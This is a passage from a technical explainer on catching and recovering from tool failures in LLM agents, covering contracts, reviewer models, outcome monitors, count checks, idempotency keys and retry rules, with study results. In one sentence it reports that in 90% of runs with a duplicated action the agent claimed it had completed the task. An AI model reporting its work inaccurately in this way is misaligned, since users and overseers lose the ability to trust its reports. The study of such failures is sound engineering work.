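The bracket is 1 if the precondition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the same operation as token masking, applied to whole tools.

After the call, the software tests the result against Q. If the result passes, its contents go into S. If it fails, the software discards it and tries the next candidate.

For the hotel agent, a developer could require that S contain the hotel, the dates, the number of nights and a total in euros, and that the total be no more than €300. The check would work like this:

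| Situation | Total in S | Booking call | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't looked up the price | None | Blocked | Yes |
| ¥21,000 a night, calculated correctly | €262.50 | Allowed | Yes |
| ¥30,000 a night, second night forgotten | €187.50 | Allowed | No, the true total is €375 |
| ¥21,000 a night, exchange rate ten times too high | €2,625 | Blocked | No, the true total is €262.50 |

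The developer can fix the third case by having the precondition recalculate the total from the price, the rate and the number of nights. The fourth case would still go wrong because the recalculation would use the same incorrect rate.

The postcondition for a booking might require a confirmation number and the right dates. When a postcondition fails, *ToolGate* usually tries another tool, which is risky here. If the service made the booking and only the confirmation was incomplete, discarding the result would remove it from the agent's record without cancelling the booking, and a second service would book a second room.

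A postcondition can also be too strict. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks about the weather in New York, and the software rejects a report of 72 degrees and sunshine because it lacks the humidity. The software then makes another call to get the humidity, which the user never asked for.

The researchers tested *ToolGate* on two benchmarks, one of which, MCP-Universe, uses real services. These are the average success rates on three groups of its tasks:

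| Version | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Without preconditions | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Without postconditions | 30.9% | 46.2% |
| Without either | 27.2% | 37.6% |

Both checks helped, but removing the check after the call did about twice as much harm as removing the one before it. The benchmark is small, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. On the 33 tasks about managing code repositories, for example, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 15 with *ToolGate* and 13 with the best competing method.

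Precondition checks blocked 17.6% of all attempted calls on MCP-Universe. Invented values, such as guessed file identifiers, accounted for 8.4%, format errors for 5.1% and missing earlier steps for 4.1%. These figures don't show how many of the blocked calls would have worked. The paper's published algorithm also doesn't fit the figure for invented values, because it tests preconditions before the model has written any arguments, when there is no guessed identifier to find. Catching one requires testing the finished call as well.

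The main drawback is that somebody has to write a contract for every tool. The researchers based theirs on the tools' official documentation, so an error in the documentation could carry over into the contract. But the agent may waste fewer calls. With GPT-5.2, the average number on the other benchmark fell from 6.78 to 4.21.

### Review by a second model

Some mistakes are hard to write a rule for. A booking for 12 May satisfies the schema and the precondition above even if the user asked for 12 June. A second model could catch the error by comparing the call with the user's request.

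In this procedure, the application holds the proposed call until the reviewer approves it. The application sends the reviewer the call, along with the user's request, the tool's description, and the earlier calls and results. The reviewer either approves the call or rejects it with a reason. After a rejection, the first model uses the reason to write a new call, which the reviewer also checks. The developer limits the number of rounds, after which the agent stops or asks the user.

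*AutoFeedback* uses a similar loop, but its checker combines fixed rules with a text-similarity model. The checker compares the tool's name, then the argument names, then their types with the documentation. If it finds a mistake, it sends the language model the mistake's location and a suggested correction. The complete system reached 100% accuracy on one set of real tools and reduced the cost of using GPT-4 Turbo by 11.85%. It also has a second loop that gives the model more detailed error messages after a call fails, so the accuracy figure doesn't show how well checking in advance works on its own.

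A reviewer model could in principle catch unsuitable tools, wrong values, missing steps and repeated bookings, which is more kinds of error than any of the other measures could catch. It would also make mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 calls are wrong, and that the reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong calls and 5% of the correct ones. It stops 16 wrong calls and 49 correct ones, so about three-quarters of its rejections are mistaken. Each review also takes time and money. A review may be worthwhile for a booking or a payment, but it makes little sense for an exchange-rate lookup that the agent can repeat.

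A reviewer can miss the same errors as the first model, especially if both are copies of the same model. It also has no access to details the user never gave.

### Faults in the tool

All of these measures act on the call, so they cannot prevent a fault in the tool itself. Even if the hotel agent's request for the yen rate fits the schema, satisfies its precondition and passes review, the service can still time out or return the wrong rate, such as 0.0625.

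## How can a wrong result that looks valid be detected?

Catching a wrong exchange rate such as 0.0625 requires examining the result itself, and agents do this unreliably. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted one fault per run into multi-step tasks for six models. The agents flagged explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of runs, but plausible wrong values in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs without an inserted fault, so they probably noticed wrong values less often than the 58.8% suggests.

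Adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check each result made no measurable difference. Yang and colleagues, however, found that instructions to verify results reduced how often the model adopted wrong values from each of their three tools. A developer who needs a dependable check will still want software outside the model to do it.

Software needs a rule to detect a wrong result that looks valid. One such rule is an outcome contract, a checkable property that a tool's result should satisfy, such as a price being positive. The postconditions in *ToolGate* are hand-written outcome contracts.

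### Learning contracts from clean runs

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) derives the contracts automatically using invariant mining, an established software engineering method that looks for properties that held every time a program ran.

The software first collects tool results from runs in which nothing went wrong. For each tool, it considers the six types of property in the table and accepts a property only if it held in every example. Most types also need a minimum number of examples. The last column shows what happens when the hotel agent's rate service returns 0.0625 instead of 0.00625:

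| Property | When the software accepts it | Does it catch 0.0625? |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields and their types | The field was in every result | No, the rate is there and is a number |
| Echoed argument | A value in the result matched the call in at least two examples | No, the reply still names yen and euros |
| Positive number | The value was above zero in at least three examples | No |
| Allowed category | At least four examples contained no more than eight different values | No, both currencies are familiar |
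| Linear relation | One number was always a fixed multiple of another, plus a constant, in at least four examples | Only if the reply has a second, correct number |
| Date order | One date never came after another in at least two examples | No |

The software then checks each new result against the tool's contracts. If the result passes, the agent receives it unchanged. If it breaks a contract, the agent receives the result with a note attached, which it can ignore. In one run, a weather tool returned text in a temperature field that had always held a whole number. The note named the field and its expected and actual types. It also listed two tools that could help, the same weather tool and an alternative service.

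The whole process is cheap. Panthi and Abdelfattah built their contracts from 400 clean workflows in under two seconds, without calling a model.

None of the contracts would normally catch the false exchange rate. A linear relation could catch it if the service returned both the price of one yen and the price of 100 yen. The second number is always 100 times the first, so a misplaced decimal point in only one of them would break the contract. Also returning the number of yen per euro wouldn't help, because a rate and its inverse aren't linearly related.

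A linear relation can also be misleading. Suppose the service converts yen to euros and returns both amounts. If the rate never changed during the clean runs, the software would accept the rule that the euro amount is always 0.00625 times the yen amount. This rule would catch a wrong rate of 0.0625, but it would also flag every correct result once the rate changed.

The positive-number contract lets through wrong numbers that have the right sign. Yang and colleagues found that models accepted such errors from a code interpreter more often than errors with the wrong sign. The models adopted roughly half of these right-sign errors even on problems they could solve alone.

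A developer could add a rule that today's exchange rate must be within 10% of yesterday's. That would stop a tenfold error, but smaller ones can get through. In 2024, Google showed 6.24 Malaysian ringgit to the dollar on a day when the highest rate in the domestic interbank market was 4.7630, according to Business Today's *BNM Claims Google Published Inaccurate MYR Exchange Rates* (2024). That figure was 31% too high and would have broken the rule. In March of that year, Google showed 4.98 when the weakest official rate was 4.7075, according to a Reuters report in Oman Observer's *Google misquoted Malaysia ringgit's exchange rate*. This error was only about 6% and would probably have passed.

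### How much the monitor helped

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the monitor on 80 of the harder workflows from ToolMaze, the benchmark of simulated tool failures, with an implicit fault in each. The contracts for a workflow never came from clean runs of the same workflow. Across two DeepSeek and two Qwen models, the monitor raised the share of completed workflows from 10.9% to 28.1%. It turned 62 failures into successes and seven successes into failures. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, completed 20 workflows with the monitor, up from 5. These gains are large, but more than 70% of the runs with the monitor still failed.

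The gain may owe more to the list of tools than to the detection of the fault. In a separate test, two DeepSeek models each attempted 57 workflows with a general warning on every tool result. These are the completed runs out of 114:

| What the agent received | Completed |
|---|---|
| Results with no warning | 29 |
| A general warning on every result | 30 |
| The same warning with a list of tools that could help | 43 |

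The warning had almost no effect without the list, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. None of ToolMaze's 270 tool descriptions names a substitute, so the list gave the agents information they would otherwise have had to work out.

The timing of the warning also seemed to matter little. In another test with the same two models, agents completed 26 of 114 runs without any warning, 33 when a warning with the list came with the suspect result, 32 when it came with a later, normal result, and 46 when it came with every result. These tests could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, so timing may still have some effect. The main practical advantage of detection here was far fewer warnings, between 80 and 91 per model instead of about 600.

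In runs without a fault, agents completed 74 of 114 workflows with the monitor and the same number without it. Although the totals were equal, the monitor did some harm. It attached at least one mistaken note in 14 of the runs. Five workflows succeeded only with the monitor and another five only without it.

When faults are rare, the detector's mistaken warnings can outnumber its correct ones. In a separate check on ToolMaze results, it flagged 79.6% of implicit faults and 1.39% of correct results. At those rates, if 10 of every 1,000 results were wrong, it would give about 8 correct warnings and 14 mistaken ones.

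Panthi and Abdelfattah also ran the detector on real responses recorded from 427 public tools, and it flagged 0.80% of them. Some were real failures. For example, a flight service reported success but returned an error message about an invalid airport code. Many others contained an unfamiliar field, which is often harmless. Nobody checked every flagged response, so 0.80% is neither a failure rate nor a false-alarm rate.

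### Comparison with a reviewer model

An alternative is to have a second model look for problems. Panthi and Abdelfattah compared the two methods on another 80 ToolMaze workflows with the same two DeepSeek models. The reviewer, a copy of the agent's own model, examined each call before it ran and could request up to five rounds of revision.

| Method | Completed, out of 160 | Gain | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
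| Agent alone | 29 | | $1.85 |
| Reviewer model | 35 | 3.75 points | $11.09 |
| Outcome monitor | 53 | 15.0 points | $1.98 |

The reviewer cost about six times as much as the agent alone, while the monitor added only 7%. The cost difference is convincing because the monitor makes no model calls, but the accuracy comparison is less fair. The reviewer examined calls, so it could notice a bad result only when the agent was about to use it. The monitor also supplied the list of alternative tools, which probably explains part of its lead. A fairer test would show the reviewer each result as it arrived and give it the same list.

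### Faults that the contracts don't describe

A detector does well on a test if the faults happen to break the properties it checks. To test the monitor on other faults, Panthi and Abdelfattah had someone who hadn't seen its contracts write eight new fault types based on the production incidents that Wu describes.

Detection fell to about 46%. The monitor caught 83% of the faults that changed a structured value, such as by putting it in the wrong field, but only 22% of those inside plausible text. It caught one of nine swapped reference numbers and none of eight truncated results. A contract can require a field to contain text, but it can't check whether the text is true.

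The monitor caught nearly half of these faults, but completion didn't improve. With one model, three workflows succeeded only with the monitor and three only without it. With the other model, there were four of each. The main reason is that agents already completed about two-thirds of the workflows despite the fault. In the original ToolMaze test, nearly nine in ten runs failed without the monitor, so there were far more failures to prevent.

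The same pattern appeared in an online shop simulated by the benchmark τ-bench. When a tool returned an impossible order status, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 6 of 50 tasks without the monitor and 20 with it. When the payment didn't match the total for the items, it completed 35 of 50 with or without the monitor.

A run can pass a benchmark and still contain wrong information. In the runs without the monitor, Panthi and Abdelfattah could trace the false value in 122 cases. It reached a later call or the final answer in 27 of them, and 17 of those 27 runs still passed. The benchmark's pass rate therefore leaves out some of the harm from false values. It would also leave out the benefit of a warning that kept a false value out of a run that would have passed anyway.

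### Checks that send extra queries

A contract can't catch some wrong results. Suppose the hotel agent asks how many hotels in Kyoto offer breakfast, and the search service ignores the breakfast filter. It returns 120, the total number of Kyoto hotels in its list, when the right answer is 45. The result passes the contract's checks because it is a positive whole number in the right field.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, test such results by asking the service related questions. If F is the full set of conditions, G is the set without one condition C, and N is the number of matches, a correct service must satisfy:

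N(F) + N(G and not C) = N(G)

For the hotels, the number with breakfast plus the number without must equal the total. The correct counts are 45 with breakfast and 75 without, which add up to 120. If the service ignores the breakfast filter only when the agent asks for hotels with breakfast, it returns all 120 for that request. The sum is then 120 + 75 = 195, and the check fails.

Wrong results that look valid are common in real services. Dip and colleagues sent plausible but misspelt or wrongly named filters to 15 public research databases, and 10 ignored at least one filter without a warning. As a result, one chemistry database returned 2,921,148 matches instead of 4,225. A simple check caught 26 of the 28 ignored filters by changing the filter's value and seeing whether the number of matches changed.

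Their main benchmark has 36 questions about how many of 400 records meet certain conditions. The service's faults are permanent. They compared their system, SilentGuard, with Outcome Monitors and with a judge model that could block an answer. These are average results for seven open-weight models when the service was faulty:

| Protection | Wrong | Correct | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
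| Outcome Monitors | 72.2% | 16.6% | 11.2% |
| Judge that blocks, without the extra queries | 70.8% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Judge that blocks, with the extra queries | 6.1% | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

The contracts in Outcome Monitors flagged only 3.5% of the faulty runs. A second model acting as a judge was equally ineffective until it saw the results of the extra queries.

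Evidence of a fault didn't reliably prevent wrong answers either if the agent could ignore it. When the software only attached a warning from the same check, 70.1% of answers were still wrong. Allowing the agent to answer that the count couldn't be determined reduced this to 18.2%, ranging from 0% to 59% across models. SilentGuard withholds the suspect number and accepts only a count that has passed the check. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newer models, gave wrong answers in 89.4% of faulty runs without protection, 11.3% with the warning and none with SilentGuard.

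SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by giving no answer, which is useful only if the user can get the answer elsewhere. If a quarter of the tasks had faults, Dip and colleagues estimate that it would answer 67% of them and that 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. An unprotected agent would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong. Accuracy on tasks without faults stayed at 84.9%.

The count check also misses errors that are consistent with one another. Suppose a search for "twin" rooms also counts "twin deluxe" rooms, and a search for rooms that aren't twins leaves out the "twin deluxe" rooms. The two counts still add up to the total. On six new types of fault, SilentGuard's checks cut wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

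An automatic repair function, which recalculated the count in a different way, did worse on these faults. It returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, and it marked 49 of the wrong ones as verified, which is worse for a user than leaving them unmarked.

The hotel agent could apply the same idea to exchange rates by requesting the rate in both directions. The yen-to-euro rate multiplied by the euro-to-yen rate should be close to 1. If the service returns 0.0625 for the first and the correct 160 for the second, the product is 10, which reveals the error. But if the service calculates the second rate from the first, it returns 16, the product is exactly 1, and the check misses the error.

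### Checking the calculation

Software can check mathematics without querying the tool. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a method that checks the algebra in a model's reasoning text while the model is still writing, so it covers mistakes that involve no tool.

A program scans the new text for finished equations and splits a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c. It skips definitions and equations the model is trying to solve, because these aren't meant to hold for every value. It then puts sample numbers into both sides of each remaining equation and compares the results. A check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and runs while the model keeps writing.

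If the two sides differ, the program stops the model and deletes everything after the faulty equation. It adds a sentence stating that the equation is wrong, usually with the two differing values, and the model continues from there. The program doesn't supply the correct step, and it interrupts each solution at most three times.

Elimelech and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 2,700 problems, with five attempts at each:

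| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers with a flagged equation and hardly changed among the others, which is good evidence that the corrections caused the improvement. The size of the gain depends on how many errors the program detects. It found a false equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model.

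The program also interrupts some solutions that would have succeeded without it. It intervened in 53.1% of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 37.6% were wrong without the program. Some of the extra interventions may be false alarms, because an equation can hold under a problem's conditions but fail for the sample numbers. Others may involve real errors that the model would have corrected later.

For the hotel agent, a check of this kind would catch 2 × 21,000 × 0.00625 = 226.5, because the correct answer is 262.5. It would accept 2 × 21,000 × 0.0625 = 2,625, which uses the wrong rate, and 21,000 × 0.00625 = 131.25, which leaves out the second night, because the arithmetic in both is correct. Elimelech and colleagues note this limitation, which exists because their program never compares an equation with the problem.

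An agent can also check a tool's answer by recalculating it with a different method. In one example from *When Tools Lie*, a tool solves x² − 11x + 24 = 0 but returns only the root 8. Substituting 8 into the equation gives 64 − 88 + 24 = 0, which confirms that root but doesn't show that another is missing. The agent finds the second root, 3, by factoring.

A check that the agent can skip provides little protection. In the same study, agents could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result, but they did so in only 7 of 54 runs with a corrupted result. In 19 of 55 runs, they used a tool that checked the mathematics by another method. They got the final answer right in 25 of the 26 runs where they used a check, though they may have used one mainly when the error was easy to see. Developers can prevent agents from skipping the check by making the software run it every time.

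### Asking a second source

An agent can't calculate today's exchange rate, so it needs a second source to check the one it was given. If the first service returns €0.0625 per yen and a second returns €0.00625, at least one is wrong, and the agent can stop before it rejects the hotel.

Comparing a rate with another source also allows a tighter limit than comparing it with the previous day's rate. On the Friday when Google showed 4.98 ringgit to the dollar, Malaysia's central bank quoted 4.7045 at 5 p.m., and the data company LSEG reported a close of 4.7020. The two reliable sources differed by about 0.05%. A rule that flagged any difference above 1% between sources would have caught Google's error but accepted the other two rates.

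However, the second source has to be independent of the first, because a single fault can make both fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. Google said its wrong rate came from an outside data provider, according to Central Banking's *Malaysian central bank rebukes Google for exchange rate error*. If the agent had compared Google's figure with one from another website that used the same provider, both could have shown the same wrong rate.

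Even a small overlap between sources makes their agreement much less reliable. Suppose two services are each wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong about once in 10,000 requests, and they would rarely return the same wrong number. If half of each service's errors come from a shared provider, both return the same wrong number about once in 200 requests, which is at least 50 times as often.

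Tao and Yin demonstrated the extreme case with 24 questions about public data tables. They gave an agent corrupted evidence for its first attempt, then had it either start again or review its work, testing each method twice per question. When the second attempt received correct evidence, the agent got 48 of 48 answers right by starting again and 47 of 48 by reviewing. When the second attempt received the same corrupted evidence, the agent got none right with either method.

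A larger number of sources doesn't solve this problem if a majority share the error. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, used four programs that classify network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. Zhang replaced the answers of up to three programs with the same wrong answer. The last column adds an independent check, which compares the raw traffic data with known examples and uses a fixed rule to choose an answer:

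| Programs with the same wrong answer | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-7B alone | Fixed rule with independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 of 4 | 71% | 72% | 100% |
| 2 of 4 | 31% | 29% | 100% |
| 3 of 4 | 0% | 7% | 83% |

The language model, which is small and fairly old, did about as badly as the vote. The independent check, a comparison with known examples, helped a great deal, but this test made it look unusually good. Used alone, the check was 100% accurate in every condition, so an investigator could have ignored the four programs. When Zhang made the check less reliable, its errors carried over into the final answers. It still helped when two or more programs were wrong, but when at most one was wrong, treating the check as an additional vote worked better.

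Two language models may also share errors even if they come from different companies. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance alone would give about 33% for a question with three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so a stronger reviewer may be less independent of the model it checks.

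The hotel agent would therefore do better to compare the service's rate with one from a central bank than to ask another model whether 0.0625 looks right. If the two rates disagree, the agent doesn't know which is correct. It can look for a third source with its own data, or tell the user that it couldn't confirm the price.

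## When is it right to repeat a failed call, and how often?

Once an agent knows that a call has failed, the simplest response is to repeat it. This often works if an exchange-rate service was briefly overloaded. Repeating the call won't help if the agent lacks permission to book, and it may book a second room if the hotel recorded the first booking but its reply got lost. So the agent, or the developer who writes its rules, has to ask first whether another attempt can succeed, then whether it is safe, and then how many attempts are worth making.

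### Can another attempt succeed?

Repeating an identical call gives a different result only if something outside the call has changed. That is likely after a transient error, but not after a fixable or unrecoverable one. A suspicious result without an error message is harder to judge. Asking for the exchange rate again takes almost no effort, but if the service returns 0.0625 a second time, that shows only that the value is stable, and it could still be wrong.

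Ordinary software can sort explicit errors in this way without consulting the model. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, the retry function stops immediately at an unrecoverable error. After a recoverable one, it waits before each new attempt:

wait = base delay × 2ⁿ × (1 + jitter)

Here *n* is the number of failures so far, and the jitter is a small random addition. With a base delay of one second, the first three waits are a little over 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The default settings cap the wait at 30 seconds and allow three retries.

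Exponential backoff, which makes the wait longer after each failed attempt, gives an overloaded service time to recover. Jitter, which randomizes the waits, keeps many clients from retrying at the same moment. *ContinuityBench* (2026) studied systems that switch to a backup model provider when the first one fails. When 100 requests moved to the backup provider at once, it accepted a handful and refused the rest. Every refused request waited exactly two seconds, so they all returned together and were refused again, until the system crashed. The crashes ended when the fixed waits were replaced with growing, randomized ones.

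Spacing out retries doesn't raise a provider's rate limit. If a provider accepts 15 requests a minute, 100 requests take nearly seven minutes however the clients space them, and a client that gives up after a few short waits will probably fail. Some services include a wait time with error 429, and the client should then use that time instead of calculating its own.

Several failures in a row also suggest a cause other than random failure. If a service fails at random 2% of the time, three calls in a row will all fail about once in 125,000 times. Three consecutive failures therefore almost always mean that the service is down or something is wrong with the request, and a fourth attempt a few seconds later is unlikely to help.

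Engineers handle long outages with a circuit breaker, which counts a service's recent failures and, after a set number, blocks further calls and returns an error immediately. The agent can then switch to another exchange-rate service instead of waiting for one timeout after another. After a cooling-off period, the breaker lets a single call through. If that call succeeds, normal traffic resumes, and if it fails, the block continues. Errors such as 403 shouldn't count towards the limit, because they don't indicate whether the service is running.

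### Is another attempt safe?

A booking that timed out is the difficult case, because the agent sees the same timeout whether the reply was lost, as in the earlier example, the request never reached the hotel, or the hotel is still processing it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that even an HTTP error from the server does not, by itself, prove that nothing happened.

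The obvious precaution is to check whether the first call worked before repeating it. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built this check into a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool. If a hotel booking times out, the wrapper waits briefly and then searches the hotel's records for it. If the complete booking is there, the wrapper reports success. If the booking is clearly absent, it sends the request again. If the records are inconclusive, it waits and checks again. The check has to cover every detail, because a record with the right name but too few nights would otherwise pass as a complete booking.

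They tested the wrapper in a simulation with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two office tasks. One was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. The simulation produced the four failures described earlier. At the highest fault level, the probabilities were 35% for a lost reply, 25% for an update that is not visible yet, 15% for a partly finished action and 10% for a conflict with someone else's change. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs, for a total of 300. Each table cell gives the figure for an agent that retried without checking, then for one with the wrapper.

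| Task and fault level | Task completed | Runs with a duplicated action |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% |

The wrapper clearly reduced duplicates, although the difference was not quite statistically significant at the low and medium fault levels of the customer task. The comparison also favors the wrapper, because the other agent had instructions to retry without checking. The completion rate doesn't reflect all the harm, since at the high fault level every customer run with the wrapper counted as complete, but a fifth of them contained a duplicated action.

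In a separate test on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried completed about 80% of runs, with duplicates in 20%. An agent that checked and then retried if necessary completed about 72%, with duplicates in 28%. The difference between these two may be chance, but the agent that retried without checking completed only about 58%, so most of the benefit evidently came from the check. A retry can repair a real failure, but the simulation can also produce a new fault during the retry.

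Checking fails when the first request is still in progress. The agent finds no booking in the hotel's records and books again, and a minute later the original request also goes through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Suppose that whenever its first request is lost, an agent completes the booking within ten minutes by sending a second one. If the first request instead takes an hour, the agent sees exactly the same thing during those ten minutes, so it still sends the second request and the user gets two rooms. The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest time a request can take.

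Li also measured how often this happens in 25,930 runs with nine recent models, using simulated services such as payments, email and support tickets. Li checked a record of every completed action to see whether each happened exactly once. When an action had gone through but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the request was still in progress, the same six models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. In 90% of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

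Agents that waited before retrying did no better. All 123 that waited at least a minute created a duplicate. In nearly all of these runs, the request took 90 seconds to go through, and the records took two or three minutes to show a new entry. The agents waited long enough for the records to show anything completed before the timeout, but not long enough for them to show the request, which went through after it.

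Agents created duplicates in 13% of runs when they had no way to check whether an action had gone through, compared with around 30% for actions they could look up but not safely repeat. Without records to search, the strong models usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened. When they could search, they took an empty result to mean that the action had not gone through.

### Idempotency keys

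A service can remove the danger by accepting idempotency keys. The agent's software attaches a unique key to the booking request, and the hotel stores the key with the booking. If a second request arrives with the same key, the hotel returns the first confirmation instead of booking another room. This works even if the first request is still in progress, because the hotel books a room only for whichever request finishes first.

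Li compared keys with waiting before checking, using four of the models. The delayed request always took 90 seconds in one version of the test and from 40 seconds to two hours in the other.

| Protection | Done exactly once, 90-second delay | Done exactly once, variable delay | Average time, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
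| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Every service accepts keys | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |

Waiting is better if the delay is short and predictable. Otherwise, idempotency keys prevent more duplicates and take far less time. The agents attached a key without being told to in 98% of the runs with a fault.

The remaining failures came from using keys incorrectly. Agents retried a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries created a duplicate. In 56 cases, the agent hadn't attached a key to the first request, and 68% of those retries created a duplicate. The server can't use a key that appears only on the retry to match it to the first request. In two more cases, the agent changed the key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both retries created duplicates.

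Keys also help when a network delivers a single request twice and the agent receives a normal confirmation, a fault that no retry rule can catch. The strongest models ended up with a duplicate in 74% of runs with this fault. Li tested four models with keys on every service, and their rate fell from 74% to 7%.

Small changes in wording can affect whether a model uses the right key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave three OpenAI models a timed-out request, its valid key and an explanation of how keys work, and in some cases a second key that was useless for this request. When the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna, running without extended reasoning, retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna did so in only 10 of 40, used the useless key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. Three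 similar wordings of each kind gave much the same result (113 and 27 out of 120 retried with the valid key). GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

It is therefore safer for software to create the key and attach it to every attempt. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute their key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the approximate time. The software should compute the key once and store it. If it recomputed the key for a retry a few seconds later, the approximate time might have changed, and the hotel would treat the retry as a new booking.

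Liu and colleagues also state precisely when an agent is justified in retrying. Let K mean that the retry uses the first attempt's key and that the service honours it, and let W be the set of all situations that fit what the agent has seen:

retry is justified = K, or in every situation in W the first attempt has ended without any effect

An empty search of the hotel's records doesn't meet this standard, because the search would also find nothing if the request were still in progress. A statement from the hotel that it rejected the request and made no booking would meet it. An unjustified retry may still turn out well if the first request happened to fail, so the researchers score the decision separately from its result.

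### Undoing completed steps

Sometimes every attempt fails after the agent has completed other parts of the task. For example, it may book a flight and then find that every hotel is full, leaving the user with nowhere to stay. The usual remedy is compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as cancelling the flight.

In the saga pattern, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, every step of a long task has a compensating action. If a later step fails permanently, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. SagaLLM, a system from 2025, applies this to language-model agents and prepares the compensating actions while it plans the task.

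Compensating for a call is different from undoing it. The airline may charge a cancellation fee, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an email, which nobody can unsend. The cancellation is also a call, so it can time out too and leave the agent unable to tell whether it went through. For this reason, Li still counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

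Where an action can't be reversed, the software can delay it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) describes a system that holds back irreversible actions until it has validated the whole sequence. The hotel agent could similarly find both a flight and a room before paying for either. Few systems help with reversal. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

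### How many attempts are worth making?

A code interpreter in a closed test environment has no lasting side effects, so an agent can safely rerun a program any number of times, but the benefit depends on whether a failure affects later attempts. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 94%. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models a less favourable case, in which a failed attempt makes the next one more likely to fail. If the success rate drops to 30% after the first failure, the chance of success within three attempts is only about 80%.

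Zhang and colleagues designed PruneTIR to avoid this decline. They first studied how Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, used a Python interpreter on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Solutions with correct answers averaged 2.0 failed calls, and those with wrong answers averaged 14.6. The medians were much closer, at 1 and 4, so a minority of runs with very many failures must account for most of the difference in averages. When the model repaired a failed call, it usually did so within a few turns.

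Harder problems may again explain part of this link. But the figures do suggest that a model that is still failing after several turns is unlikely to succeed by carrying on. PruneTIR therefore applies three rules:

- **Delete after success.** When a corrected call finally runs, the software removes the failed calls and their error messages from the context. It keeps the working call and the reasoning that led to it.
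- **Restart when stuck.** If two further turns after a failed call also fail, the software deletes all of these attempts. The model then writes a new call from the point just before the first failure.
- **Suspend the tool.** If the model gets stuck again after repeated restarts (the limit is two), the software adds a sentence telling it to stop using the interpreter for now and calculate by hand.

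Zhang and colleagues added the rules one at a time and averaged the results over 32 runs:

| Rules in use | Correct on AIME 2024 | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 7.7 |
| Delete after success | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| Delete and restart | 69.6% | 4.9 |
| All three | 72.7% | 4.2 |

Accuracy rose by 10.6 points with 45.5% fewer calls. Restarting accounted for about half of the accuracy gain and most of the reduction in calls, while deleting old errors after a successful repair had comparatively little effect.

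The improvement was smaller for a larger model and for harder problems. Qwen3-14B rose from 71.7% to 76.0% on the same competition, and Qwen3-8B rose from 31.0% to 35.4% on BeyondAIME, a harder set. On questions in biology, physics and chemistry, Qwen3-8B rose from 47.1% to 50.0% and made about half as many calls.

The model made fewer calls but didn't use less computing. It still has to write the text that the software later deletes, and its total output on AIME 2024 rose by nearly half. A developer could instead have the model solve each problem three times and take the most common answer. This scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, slightly above PruneTIR, but 56.7% on AIME 2025, compared with PruneTIR's 60.9%. It also needs about twice as much text as PruneTIR, so the three rules are more efficient.

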